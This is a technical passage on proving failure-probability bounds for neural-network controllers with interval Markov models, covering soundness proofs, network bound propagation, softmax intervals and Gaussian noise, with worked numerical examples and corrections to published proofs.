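Fail(k, x) ≤ Vₖ(q) for every horizon k, every cell q and every state x in q.

The proof is by induction on k. Suppose first that k = 0. If x is a failure state, then q contains a failure state and counts as failed, so V₀(q) = 1. If x is not a failure state, then Fail(0, x) = 0, and V₀(q) can't be lower than that.

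Now suppose that the claim holds for k − 1. If q counts as failed, then Vₖ(q) = 1 and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise x is not a failure state. Pick a piece qⱼ that contains x, and let the adversary choose action j. For the probabilities, let it copy the network's behaviour at x:

p(q′) = Σ π(x, a), over the actions a with Ê(qⱼ, a) = q′.

This choice is feasible. Each π(x, a) lies between π_L(qⱼ, a) and π_U(qⱼ, a), so each p(q′) lies between P_L(q, j, q′) and P_U(q, j, q′). The p(q′) add up to 1 because the network's own probabilities do. The rest is a short chain:

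| Step | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| Fail(k, x) = Σ π(x, a) · Fail(k − 1, E(x, a)) | Recursion for the concrete system |
| ≤ Σ π(x, a) · Vₖ₋₁(Ê(qⱼ, a)) | E(x, a) lies in Ê(qⱼ, a), so the claim for k − 1 applies |
| = Σ p(q′) · Vₖ₋₁(q′) | Actions with the same abstract successor are grouped |
| ≤ Vₖ(q) | p is feasible, and the adversary does at least as well with its best choice |

The start x = 1.3 in cell B shows how much each inequality loosens the bound. The network chooses R there with probability 0.418, which leads to 2.3, and from 2.3 it chooses R with probability 0.193, so the true two-step failure probability is 0.081. Replacing the state 2.3 by the whole cell C, whose one-step bound is 0.25, gives 0.418 × 0.25 ≈ 0.105. Letting the adversary raise the probability of R in cell B to 0.5 gives the final bound of 0.125.

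Bacci and Parker's published proof takes a slightly different approach and needs a repair. Its adversary gives every transition its upper probability, which isn't feasible because these probabilities usually add up to more than 1. In B, for example, they are 0.5 for moving to C and 0.75 for moving to A. With these weights, the four-step value from B would be 0.219, while the IMDP's real maximum is 0.203. Proving that the failure probability is at most 0.219 doesn't establish that it is at most 0.203. The proof works if the adversary copies the network's probabilities instead, so the theorem stands as stated. The corresponding proof for faulty actuators in Bacci's thesis doesn't have this problem, because the fault model fixes the probabilities and the adversary doesn't choose them.

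The argument allows cells to overlap. If x lies in several cells, the bound of each is valid and one may use the lowest. The pieces of a cell may also overlap, as long as they cover it. Bacci asks for disjoint pieces, arguing that the model would otherwise not be a correct over-approximation, but with one IMDP action per piece, an overlap only gives the adversary a redundant choice.

The proof also works for fixed grids. When the successors fall in several cells, the adversary assigns each action's probability to the cell that contains E(x, a), which the wider intervals allow.

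A user may want to know which starting states are acceptable, not just the worst case. In their work on faulty actuators, Bacci and Parker collect all starting cells whose bound is below a chosen threshold. By the theorem, every state in these cells meets the threshold. A state outside them may be unsafe, or it may just share a cell with a worse state.

### What if a premise is false?

The theorem covers only E and π as the user wrote them. If E is wrong, the bound may not hold for the real system. Suppose R moves the example system by 1.1 in reality but by 1 in the model. In the model, no start in B can fail within one step, so the IMDP gives a one-step bound of 0. The real system, started at 1.95, moves right with probability 0.26 and lands at 3.05, which is a failure. Splitting the cells further would not reveal the mistake, because the smaller cells would use the same wrong dynamics.

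One remedy is to model the error as a bounded disturbance. Bacci and colleagues add an unknown vector from a fixed set to the state at each step and to the network's observations, and their abstract successors enclose the results for every vector in the set. If we assume only that R moves the system by between 1 and 1.1, the successors of B fill [2, 3.1). This interval overlaps the failure region, so the one-step bound rises to 0.5. Cutting B at 1.9 confines the overlap to the successors of [1.9, 2) and lowers the bound to 0.271, exactly the worst case for a move of 1.1.

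Allowing for sensor errors makes proofs harder to find. The method of Bacci and colleagues proves that a controller never fails, with no probabilities involved. In cruise-control tests, it succeeded for 20 of 22 controllers when sensor readings were exact, but for only 5 when readings could be off by up to 0.05.

An uncertain fault probability is easier to handle. If an actuator fails with probability 0.2 according to the manual but perhaps 0.3 in practice, the IMDP can use the interval [0.2, 0.3] directly. When no trustworthy model exists, the transition intervals can be estimated from data. Bahmani and colleagues do this for unknown noise, and *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) does it for systems available only as a black-box simulator. The guarantee then also depends on the sample.

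Even a model with the right physics approximates continuous time with discrete steps. Bacci and colleagues use a simple numerical rule to update the state of the cart and pole every 0.02 or 0.001 seconds. Their proof covers the states this rule produces, but not the motion between them.

The user sets the rule for labelling unsafe cells, and it must count a cell as failed if any part of it is unsafe. For example, R moves the starting cell [1.2, 2.2) to [2.2, 3.2). Most of the new cell is safe, including its midpoint, so a program that tested only the midpoint would report a one-step bound of 0, although the start x = 2 fails with probability 0.25. Under the correct rule, the new cell counts as failed and the bound becomes 0.445, the highest probability of R anywhere in the starting cell. This bound is sound but nearly twice the true worst case. Splitting the starting cell at 2 lowers the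 bound to exactly 0.25.

If the bounds on the network are too narrow, the adversary may be unable to copy the network's behaviour at some state, and the proof then fails. Estimating the bounds by sampling causes this error. At 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, the network chooses R with probabilities between 0.293 and 0.445, but the true range in B is 0.25 to 0.5. With the sampled range, the two-step bound would be 0.111, below the true worst case of 0.125. Bacci and Parker sample the network to help decide which cells to split and where, but they compute their final intervals with an optimiser that covers the whole cell.

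The optimiser has to be set up correctly too. The usual encoding of a ReLU unit contains a constant M, which Bacci and colleagues say must be large enough for the values a neuron can take. With M = 1.5 in the running example, the encoding has no solution for x above 2.5. The optimiser's search would then exclude the right half of cell C, and it would report 0.161 instead of 0.1 as the lowest probability of R in the cell. Propagating intervals through the network layer by layer gives an M that is certain to be large enough.

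For networks that always pick a single action, the corresponding danger lies along the boundary between two actions. Bacci and Parker split each cell until the network picks the same action throughout each piece or the pieces reach a minimum size. If the network's choice still varies within a piece of that size, the finite model must allow either action there, because dropping the piece or guessing its action could remove real behaviour.

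The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. An optimiser maximising a logit normally stops once the best value it has found is close enough to an upper bound it has established. If it stops with a best value of 1.9998 and an upper bound of 2.0001, the true maximum could be anywhere between them, so only 2.0001 is safe to use as the bound. Optimisers also accept solutions that violate constraints by tiny amounts, and rounding can make them discard cases they should have kept.

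For most bounds, such errors are far too small to change the reported digits. A bound of exactly 0 is more vulnerable because it depends on yes-or-no tests of whether a cell touches the unsafe set. If one cell extends into the unsafe set by a billionth and the program misses the overlap, the true probability may be far from 0.

A program can guard against numerical error by rounding every lower end down and every upper end up, so that the computed interval always contains the exact one. It can also enlarge the unsafe set and widen the probability intervals by more than the known tolerances, or check the optimiser's answers in exact rational arithmetic. The deployed network rounds too, so its outputs may differ slightly from those of the idealised function in the proof, and the intervals need a margin for that difference. Bacci and Parker, who use the commercial optimiser Gurobi to bound the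 network, don't discuss rounding or tolerances. The proof of their bounds is complete, but their computed figures rest on the assumption that numerical errors were negligible.

### Why the construction gives no lower bound

The max–min value need not be a lower bound on the failure probability. Bacci and Parker don't explain why, but there are two reasons.

The maximisation over actions is one of them. In the concrete system, the state's position determines the piece of the cell, and nobody chooses it. Maximising selects the most dangerous piece, even if the starting state lies in a safer one. This is why, with B cut at 1.5, the max–min value of 0.037 exceeded the true probability of 0.030 at x = 1.9.

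The labelling rule could make the lower bound invalid even if every cell had a single piece. Throughout the starting cell [1.2, 2.2), the network chooses R with probability at least 0.211, and R leads to a cell that counts as failed, so the max–min value for one step is 0.211. But a system starting at 1.5 can't fail in one step, since R only takes it to 2.5. Minimising over actions as well doesn't help, because there is only one action. The min–min value was a valid lower bound in the running example only because each of its cells is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe.

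A sound lower bound on the failure probability needs a second calculation on the same IMDP, in which a cell counts as failed only if all of its states are failure states, and both choices are made to minimise that probability. The induction then works with the inequalities reversed. The true behaviour is still one of the available choices, so the minimum can't exceed the true failure probability. The unfolding stops at cells that lie only partly in the unsafe set, so one must either explore them further or give them a value of 0. Assigning 0 is sound but may make the lower bound very weak.

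## Bounding what the network does on a region

The soundness proof holds for any numbers π_L and π_U that enclose the network's action probabilities on a cell. In the running example, a short formula gives these numbers. For a trained network, a program has to compute them from the weights, once for every piece of every cell. An enclosure that is too wide raises the final bound, though the bound stays sound, and the model can have only a few cells if the computation is too slow.

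### Passing a region through the layers

Abstract interpretation analyses a program by running it on sets instead of single values. It replaces each operation with one that takes an enclosure of the possible inputs and returns an enclosure of the possible outputs. Chaining these operations gives an enclosure of everything the program can produce. A ReLU network is easy to analyse this way because it contains only two kinds of operation, weighted sums and ReLUs.

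The simplest method is interval propagation, which computes a lower and an upper bound on the value of every unit. For a weighted sum Σ wᵢxᵢ + b with each xᵢ in [lᵢ, uᵢ], the lower bound uses lᵢ where wᵢ is positive and uᵢ where wᵢ is negative, and the upper bound uses the opposite choices. A ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as evaluating the network twice.

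The running example has only one hidden unit, too few to tell the methods apart, so this comparison uses a policy with two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x + 0.5), and logits z_L = 2h₁ and z_R = h₂. The probability of R depends only on the difference d = z_L − z_R, because P(R) = 1/(1 + exp(d)). On the cell [−1, 1], d is 0 up to x = −0.5, falls to −0.5 at x = 0, and then rises to 0.5 at x = 1, so its true range is [−0.5, 0.5].

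Interval propagation gives the exact ranges [0, 1] for h₁ and [0, 1.5] for h₂. But it gives [−1.5, 2] for d, which is three and a half times as wide as the true range, because it doesn't account for both units depending on the same x. For example, d = 2 would require h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 at the same x, but h₁ = 1 only at x = 1, and h₂ = 0 only for x ≤ −0.5.

In larger networks this loss builds up from layer to layer. A unit with 64 inputs and weights of average size 0.1 gets an interval 6.4 times as wide as its inputs' intervals, and after two such layers the factor is about 41. The real network's range is narrower because many of the variations in the inputs cancel.

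### Undecided ReLUs

A ReLU unit is decided on a cell if its input has the same sign throughout the cell. It then acts as either zero or the identity, and a method that tracks linear relations can treat it exactly. If the input y ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the unit is undecided, and its graph bends at y = 0.

The triangle relaxation replaces the bent graph with the smallest convex region around it:

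h ≥ 0, h ≥ y, and h ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

The last line joins the two ends of the graph. For the two-unit policy, these upper lines are h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ 0.75(x + 1). Since all the constraints are linear, a linear program can find the lowest and highest d that satisfy them, which are −0.75 and 0.5. The upper end is now exact, but the lower end is not, because at x = 0 the triangle allows h₂ to be 0.75 when it is really 0.5.

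The triangle has area −lu/2, so halving both l and u for an undecided unit cuts the area to a quarter. Smaller cells also leave fewer units undecided. In deeper networks, a unit's l and u are computed from the bounds on earlier layers, so loose bounds there make every later triangle larger.

### Carrying linear bounds backwards

Solving a linear program for every bound is slow. A faster method keeps one lower line and one upper line for each unit and substitutes them into the output, working backwards from the last layer to the input.

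To bound d = 2h₁ − h₂ from below, replace h₁ by a lower line and h₂ by its upper line. Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 lies below ReLU(x), so

d ≥ 2αx − 0.75(x + 1) = (2α − 0.75)x − 0.75.

On the cell [−1, 1], the right-hand side is at least −0.75 − |2α − 0.75|. This bound is −1.5 with α = 0, no better than intervals, and a worse −2 with α = 1. With α = 0.375 the terms in x cancel and the bound is −0.75, which matches the linear program. Every slope gives a sound bound, so a program can search for one that gives a tight bound.

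Backward substitution gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic because it can cancel terms in the same variable before inserting that variable's range. It consists of matrix multiplications, which a GPU can perform for many cells at once. The work grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, because bounding each layer requires a separate substitution through all the layers before it.

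### Exact bounds from mixed-integer programming

For exact bounds on the logits, Bacci and Parker use mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU with input y and output h gets a switch s that is either 0 or 1, and the constraints are

0 ≤ h − y ≤ M·s and 0 ≤ h ≤ M·(1 − s).

If s = 0, the first pair forces h = y, so the unit is on. If s = 1, the second pair forces h = 0, so it is off. As before, M must be at least as large as the largest absolute value y can take. The cell adds one linear inequality for each direction of its template.

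An M that is much too large keeps the encoding correct but slows the solver. The optimiser starts by letting the switches take fractional values, and the constraints then imply only that h ≤ (y + M)/2. For h₁ at x = 1, M = 10 allows an output of 5.5 where the true value is 1. Replacing M with u in the limit on h, and with −l in the limit on h − y, makes the fractional problem exactly the triangle relaxation. Exact solvers therefore benefit from having good approximate bounds on each unit beforehand.

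The optimiser then fixes switches one at a time and discards combinations that cannot improve on the best value found. In the two-unit policy, it finds that d is lowest at x = 0 and highest at x = 1. In the worst case, the number of combinations it must check doubles with every undecided unit. The largest policies of Bacci and Parker have 128 hidden units, which allows up to 2¹²⁸ combinations. On a small cell, however, most units are decided.

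Splitting can also make the methods that need less compute exact. In the example, the cell [−1, 1] can be split at 0, where h₁ switches. In the left half, h₁ is 0 and h₂ lies in [0, 0.5], so d lies in [−0.5, 0]. In the right half, both units are on and d = x − 0.5. Together the halves give the true range. Branch and bound repeats this process until the bounds are tight enough, splitting either the input region or the phases of undecided units.

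| Method | Range of d | Probability of R | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−1.5, 2] | [0.119, 0.818] | About two evaluations of the network |
| Backward linear bounds, best slopes | [−0.75, 0.5] | [0.378, 0.679] | Matrix products, plus a search for slopes |
| Triangle relaxation | [−0.75, 0.5] | [0.378, 0.679] | One linear program per bound |
| Mixed-integer programming, or linear bounds after one split | [−0.5, 0.5] | [0.378, 0.622] | Exponential in the worst case |

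### What current verifiers can do

Neural network verifiers have competed on shared problems every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on the seven tools that finished the 2025 contest. The winner, α,β-CROWN, propagates linear bounds backwards through the network on a GPU, tunes them by gradient ascent, and combines them with branch and bound. It uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks, after linear propagation has supplied tight bounds for the units. NeuralSAT came second with a design based on SAT solvers, which record each contradictory combination of choices to avoid trying it again.

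PyRAT came third. It had come second the year before, according to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024). It uses zonotopes, which describe the value of each unit as a weighted sum of shared variables. Because the sums for two units can contain the same variable, their variations can cancel, as in backward substitution.

The networks in the contest ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. One long-standing benchmark consists of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 hidden units and about 13,000 parameters. The original verification runs on it took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025 each problem had a time limit of 116 seconds. Bacci and Parker's pendulum policy is small by these standards, with two inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units, three outputs and about 4,500 parameters.

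An IMDP, however, requires bounds for thousands of pieces. At 116 seconds each, 10,000 pieces would take over 13 days. Contest problems are also yes-or-no questions about whether a property holds on a region, but an IMDP requires numerical bounds. A yes-or-no verifier can be used to find a bound by bisection. Each check of whether a logit stays below a threshold halves the range of candidate thresholds, so ten checks narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. Tools based on bound propagation can return a bound directly.

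A verifier can also be wrong. The contest gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one, and two of its benchmarks were designed to catch such errors. In one, every property was false, and the designers had placed some of the counterexamples where they would be hard for standard searches to find. The other encoded logical formulas whose answers were known in advance.

Some tools can return answers that aren't guaranteed to be correct, and these answers can't supply the intervals for a sound IMDP. SobolBox searches by sampling, and its developer describes its safety verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. NNV has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

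### Networks that pick one action

Many trained networks compute a score for each action and always take the highest-scoring one. For such a policy, we need to find which actions it takes in a cell. Bacci and Parker do this in their work on faulty actuators with an algorithm called MOSAIC. For each action a, they add an "action layer" to the network, whose output is negative where the network picks a and positive where it picks another action.

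The highest score among the other actions minus the score of a is negative where the network picks a and positive where it picks another action. Extra ReLU layers can compute this difference as a single output, because max(p, q) = p + ReLU(q − p), so the sign of that output shows where the network picks a.

MOSAIC bounds this output on the cell with the triangle relaxation and distinguishes three cases:

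- If the upper bound is below 0, the network picks a everywhere in the region.
- If the lower bound is above 0, it picks a nowhere in the region.
- If the bounds lie on either side of 0, MOSAIC splits the region in half and examines both halves.

Ordinary branch and bound looks for the lowest or highest value and discards regions that cannot contain it. MOSAIC has to classify every region, so it keeps them all.

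Suppose the two-unit policy always takes the action with the larger logit, and consider the cell [0, 1.2]. For action L, the added output is z_R − z_L = 0.5 − x. It ranges from −0.7 to 0.5 on the cell, so MOSAIC splits the cell at 0.6. On [0.6, 1.2] the output is at most −0.1, so the policy always picks L. [0, 0.6] is still undecided, so MOSAIC splits it at 0.3. On [0, 0.3] the output is at least 0.2, so the policy never picks L there, while [0.3, 0.6] remains undecided.

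Interval propagation would require more splits. On [0, 0.3] it bounds z_R within [0.5, 0.8] and z_L within [0, 0.6], so its lower bound on z_R − z_L is −0.1 and the region would stay undecided.

Splitting never removes the boundary between two actions. In this example, each round leaves one undecided piece, half as wide as the one before. With more state variables, the boundary is a surface, and the number of undecided pieces grows as they shrink. For the pole on a cart, which has four variables, halving the width of the pieces multiplies the number of undecided ones by about eight. MOSAIC therefore stops splitting at a minimum size.

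Katz and colleagues use a verifier to find the set of actions the network could take somewhere in a cell, then let the adversary use any of these actions from any point in the cell. Any action the verifier cannot rule out stays in the set, which can raise the failure bound but cannot make it unsound.

Since these verifier calls take a lot of computation, Katz and colleagues can first evaluate the network at the corners of the cell. If two corners give different actions, the program can split the cell without calling the verifier. If all the corners give the same action, the call is still necessary, because the network may give a different action inside the cell.

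### Policies that sample their action

A softmax policy usually gives every action some probability in every state, so the set of possible actions says nothing useful about it. The probability of action a is

P(a) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(z_j − z_a)), where the sum runs over the other actions j.

P(a) rises with the action's own logit and falls when any other logit rises. If each logit z_j lies in [l_j, u_j] on the cell, then the highest value to allow for is

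π_U(a) = exp(u_a) / (exp(u_a) + Σ exp(l_j)).

The upper bound is computed from the upper logit of action a and the lower logits of all the other actions, while the lower bound π_L(a) is computed from the lower logit of a and the upper logits of the others.

In the running example, z_R = h and z_L = (1 + ln 3)h. On cell B, h runs from 0 to 1, so z_R lies in [0, 1] and z_L in [0, 2.099]. The formula gives a lower bound of 1/(1 + exp(2.099)), about 0.109, and an upper bound of 1/(1 + exp(−1)), about 0.731. The true range is [0.25, 0.5].

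The bounds on both logits are already exact, so a better optimiser would not help. The upper bound combines the largest z_R, near x = 2, with the smallest z_L, at x = 1, though no single state has both values. Smaller cells reduce the error only gradually. On [1, 1.5) the upper bound is still 0.622, and a cell starting at 1 would have to be no wider than 0.04 to bring the bound within 0.01 of the true 0.5.

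Bounding the difference between the logits fixes this. On B the hidden unit is on, so z_L − z_R = (x − 1) · ln 3, which ranges from 0 to ln 3. Substituting these endpoints gives exactly 0.5 and 0.25.

| Cell | Each logit separately | Difference of logits | True range for R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | [0.109, 0.731] | [0.25, 0.5] | [0.25, 0.5] |
| C | [0.039, 0.475] | [0.1, 0.25] | [0.1, 0.25] |

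The error carries over to the failure bound and grows with each step. With separate logit bounds, the two-step bound from B is 0.731 × 0.475, about 0.348, instead of 0.125.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, state the softmax bounds in terms of these differences. They point out that subtracting separate logit bounds always gives valid bounds on a difference, but that tighter ones may be available. One can obtain these by adding a final layer that subtracts one logit from another and bounding its output with any of the methods above.

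Bounding the differences between logits need not take longer than bounding each logit separately. For k actions, Bacci and Parker solve 2k optimisation problems per piece to find the minimum and maximum of each logit. Bounding every difference takes k(k − 1) problems, because the maximum of z_j − z_a is minus the minimum of z_a − z_j. That is two problems instead of four with two actions, six either way with three, and 20 instead of 10 with five. Their benchmarks have two or three actions, so bounding differences would not have increased the number of problems.

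The formula that Bacci and Parker print for combining the logit bounds also contains an error. In the preprint of their paper, the upper bound for an action compares its upper logit with 1 − l_j for each other action j, when it should use l_j. Bacci repeats the formula in his thesis. It does not give an upper bound in general. With two actions whose logits are exactly 0 and −5, the first action has probability 0.993, but the printed formula gives an upper bound of 0.002. In cell A of the running example, where both logits are 0, it gives 0.269 for an action with probability 0.5.

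The theorem that the IMDP bounds the failure probability is unaffected, since it assumes correct intervals. The reported figures may be affected, depending on what the program computed. In cell A, the printed formula gives an upper bound of 0.269 for both L and R, so the two probabilities cannot add up to 1. A solver that checks its input would reject such a model, so a misprint seems more likely than a fault in the program, but the text alone is not enough to confirm this.

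### More than two actions

With two actions, exact bounds on the logit difference give exact bounds on the action probabilities. With three or more actions, the logit differences may reach their extremes at different states, in which case the probability bounds are loose again.

Suppose that on some cell the logits of three actions are 0, t and −t, with t anywhere between −1 and 1. Each of the other two logits can be as low as −1, so the difference bounds give an upper bound of 1/(1 + 2e⁻¹), about 0.576, on the first action's probability. The true maximum is 1/3, at t = 0, because the two logits have opposite signs and cannot both be −1 for the same t.

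The convex bounds of Wei and colleagues retain this information. Write P for the probability of the action and q for the denominator 1 + Σ exp(z_j − z_a), so that P = 1/q. Since q is a sum of exponentials, it is a convex function of the logits. Let π_L and π_U be the constant bounds from the logit differences. The graph of 1/q lies below the straight line joining its two ends, and therefore

P ≤ π_L + π_U − π_L·π_U·q.

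The right-hand side is a concave function of the logits, which means that standard optimisers can reliably find its maximum over a convex relaxation of the network. In the example, π_L is 0.155 and q is at least 3, so the bound falls to 0.463. A second version draws the straight line after taking logarithms:

P ≤ π_L + (π_U − π_L) · ln(1/(q·π_L)) / ln(π_U/π_L).

This gives 0.400. Wei and colleagues prove that this logarithmic upper bound is never looser than the other, and that both improve on the linear bounds from earlier work on transformers. Those linear bounds give 0.689 here, which is worse than the constant 0.576. The logarithmic lower bound is provably tighter with two actions. With more than two there are exceptions, though Wei and colleagues found few in their experiments.

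They tested the bounds on transformers and on the uncertainty estimates of network ensembles, not on control policies. In an IMDP, the alternative to tighter bounds is to split the cell. Splitting the example cell at t = 0 and using only the constant bounds gives 0.422 on each half, which is nearly as good as the logarithmic bound on the whole cell. But splitting makes the finite model larger, and the extra cell has its own successors at every later step. Tighter softmax bounds are therefore most attractive when the horizon is long or the policy has many actions.

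### Continuous actions

Some networks output the action itself, such as a force or a steering angle. The simplest enclosure is a range for each output, which any of the methods above can compute. One then finds the possible next states by combining every state in the cell with every action in the range, including pairs that never occur together.

Suppose the next state is x + u, and on the cell [1, 2] the network's output u always stays within 0.05 of −0.5x. The output range is [−1.05, −0.45], so the next state appears to lie anywhere in [−0.05, 1.55]. Linear bounds keep the connection between state and action:

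−0.5x − 0.05 ≤ u ≤ −0.5x + 0.05.

Adding x gives a next state between 0.5x − 0.05 and 0.5x + 0.05, so it lies in [0.45, 1.05] for this cell. This interval is less than half as wide as the one from output ranges alone, and it shows the controller's corrective effect. With those ranges, a stabilising controller can easily appear to let the state drift, because the verifier pairs the weakest correction with the largest deviation.

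Backward propagation produces linear bounds of this kind as a by-product, because it expresses the output in terms of the input before inserting the cell's limits. The alternative is to fit a linear model to the network, choose an error margin, and use a verifier to check that the network's output always stays within that margin of the model. One of the benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues describe poses this problem for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images.

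That network starts with a generator that produces the image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two variables describing the surroundings. The combined network has about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs, so a cell is a region in four dimensions rather than in image space. The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce, which may differ from what a real camera would record.

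The contest's file format cannot express a condition that relates outputs to inputs. The benchmark's networks therefore pass the inputs through to the last layer, where a linear layer is added, much as one can add a layer to compute the difference of two logits. If the dynamics also contain continuous noise, the linear bounds are used to calculate the transition probabilities.

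## Neural controllers under continuous noise

Under continuous noise, the same command from the same state can lead to any of several cells. For example, a gust of random strength may push a drone slightly or far off course.

Let the neural policy π output a command, such as a force, and let the system move by

x′ = f(x, π(x)) + w,

where x′ is the next state and w is fresh noise from a known distribution. The policy is deterministic here, so all the randomness comes from w. The transition kernel, which gives the probability of landing in a set B, now depends on x alone, because x determines the command. We can therefore write it as T(B | x). Different points of a cell q have different kernels, and the IMDP records the extremes:

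P_L(q, q′) = min T(q′ | x) and P_U(q, q′) = max T(q′ | x), over all x in q.

Each cell has a single action, so the model is an interval Markov chain.

The soundness proof changes very little. For a start x in q, the adversary again copies the true behaviour, this time by choosing p(q′) = T(q′ | x) for every cell q′. These probabilities lie within the intervals by definition, and they add up to 1 if the cells cover every place the noise can reach. Replacing each possible next state by the cell that contains it then gives

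Fail(k, x) ≤ Σ T(q′ | x) · Vₖ₋₁(q′) ≤ Vₖ(q).

A policy may also sample from a few actions while noise disturbs the motion. The kernel is then the average of the kernels for each action, weighted by the action probabilities. A sound upper bound for the interval is the sum, over all actions, of the action's highest probability in q times the highest probability of landing in q′ under that action, capped at 1.

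### Computing the intervals by integration

Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta (2015), in *Formal Verification and Synthesis for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, used this minimum and maximum to build interval models of systems without neural networks. Their first test system has two state variables and is defined on a square with sides of length 4. Each step applies a fixed linear map and adds Gaussian noise, cut off at ±0.4 in each direction. They started with 16 cells and split them until the lower and upper bounds on the property's probability were less than 0.05 apart wherever the answer was still undecided.

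Finding the states with a probability below 0.05 of moving into an obstacle region at the next step took 310 cells and 4.8 hours. Finding the initial states from which the system has a probability of at least 0.9 of reaching a destination without hitting an obstacle took 1,163 cells and 51.4 hours. Numerical integration accounted for most of that time. In a second case study, where the program also had to choose among three sets of dynamics, building and refining the model took 367 hours, while computing the strategy took only 2.2 hours.

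Lahijanian and colleagues define the interval endpoints as the exact minimum and maximum over the cell, but their program evaluated the integrals only at points 0.01 apart. The true extreme may lie between two such points, so the computed intervals can be slightly too narrow. The error is probably small, because under their noise, moving the mean of the next state by 0.01 in one direction changes any landing probability by less than 0.02. A strict proof would still have to widen the intervals to allow for it.

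### Why Gaussian noise makes this easier

When the noise is additive, the transition kernel depends on x only through m = f(x, π(x)), which is the mean of the next state if the noise has mean zero. Given the range of m over a cell, one can compute the transition intervals without analyzing the network again.

Take one state variable and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The probability of landing in [a, b] is

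Φ((b − m)/σ) − Φ((a − m)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Moving m slightly to the right brings in some probability at the left end a and loses some at the right end b. The gain exceeds the loss as long as m is closer to a than to b. The landing probability therefore rises until m reaches the midpoint of the target and falls afterwards. Its maximum over a range of means is at the mean closest to the midpoint, and its minimum is at the mean farthest away. Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems*, prove this for all noise whose density is symmetric with a single peak.

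Suppose the mean lies in [0.4, 0.8] for all states of a cell and σ = 0.5. The intervals are approximately:

| Next state | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 0.055, at mean 0.8 | 0.212, at mean 0.4 |
| In [0, 1] | 0.601, at mean 0.8 | 0.683, at mean 0.5 |
| In [1, 2] | 0.114, at mean 0.4 | 0.336, at mean 0.8 |
| Above 2 | 0.001, at mean 0.4 | 0.008, at mean 0.8 |

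The maximum for [0, 1] lies inside the range of means. A program that tried only the two ends would report 0.673 and so understate it. (The table rounds to the nearest digit, so its entries aren't strictly sound. The lowest probability of landing above 2, for instance, is really 0.0007.)

When the noise is independent in each state variable and the cells are boxes, the probability of landing in a cell is a product with one factor per variable. Dutreix and Coogan maximise each factor separately and multiply the results. This gives a sound upper bound because no mean can exceed the separate maximum in any variable, but the bound can be loose. Suppose the possible means of two variables lie on the line from (0.5, 1.5) to (1.5, 0.5), with σ = 0.5 in both directions. The product of the separate maxima for landing in the unit square is 0.466, while the true maximum is 0.228, at (1, 1).

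In return, the method needs no search over the cell and no numerical integration. Each bound takes two evaluations of the cumulative distribution function per variable. A two-variable grid with 2,500 cells has 6.25 million pairs of cells, so computing all the lower and upper bounds takes 50 million evaluations, which a modern computer can do in seconds.

Noise isn't always additive. The force of a gust, for example, can depend on the aircraft's speed. Gracia and Lahijanian handle such cases by dividing the possible noise values into pieces and enclosing, for each piece, all the next states it can produce from the cell. The lower end of a transition interval is the total probability of the pieces whose enclosure lies entirely inside the target, and the upper end is the total for those whose enclosure touches it.

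The more general method gives wider probability intervals. In the example with means in [0.4, 0.8], the noise must lie between −0.4 and 0.2 to bring every mean into [0, 1], and between −0.8 and 0.6 to bring at least one there. Even with extremely thin noise pieces, the probability interval for reaching [0, 1] is therefore about [0.444, 0.830], compared with [0.601, 0.683] from the midpoint rule. The interval is wider because the calculation allows a different starting point in the cell for each noise value, although the system is already at one particular point when the noise arrives.

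### Noise that leaves the grid

With Gaussian noise, some probability always goes to the extra state that stands for everything outside the grid. This state is absorbing, meaning it returns to itself with probability 1. If leaving the grid counts as a failure, this state has value 1 at every step of robust value iteration.

Lahijanian and colleagues instead assume that the system never leaves its domain. Their truncated noise makes this true in the first case study, where no coordinate can exceed 1.4 after a step and the edge is at 2. The assumption doesn't quite hold in the second, where two of the three sets of dynamics can take a coordinate from the corner (2, 2) to 2.2 and 2.4, and the model has no state for these cases.

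To show how the absorbing state works, let x′ = x + u + w with σ = 0.5, and let the network output u = 0.4 − 0.6x, so the mean of x′ is 0.4 + 0.4x. The grid has a left cell [0, 1), with means in [0.4, 0.8], and a right cell [1, 2), with means in [0.8, 1.2]. Everything else is outside the grid.

| From | To the left cell | To the right cell | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left cell | [0.601, 0.683] | [0.114, 0.336] | [0.063, 0.213] |
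| Right cell | [0.336, 0.601] | [0.336, 0.601] | [0.046, 0.063] |

The last column comes from applying the midpoint rule to the whole grid [0, 2) and subtracting the result from 1. Adding the separate upper bounds for "below 0" and "above 2" would give 0.220 for the left cell, which is sound but slightly too high because the two upper bounds occur at different means.

Robust value iteration gives one-step failure bounds of 0.213 for the left cell and 0.063 for the right, and two-step bounds of 0.363 and 0.212. Numerical integration gives a true two-step failure probability of about 0.305 from x = 0. The 0.363 bound is higher because the model treats every state that lands in the left cell as if it were at the cell's worst point.

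The grid must be wide enough that the outside state doesn't dominate the result. Suppose a controller keeps the mean between −1 and 1, again with σ = 0.5. If the grid ends at ±2, the probability of leaving it can be 2.3% per step, which by itself can raise the bound to 0.90 after 100 steps. If the grid ends at ±3, leaving adds at most 0.0032 over the same 100 steps. The wider grid needs 50% more cells for each variable.

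### Joining the network to the dynamics

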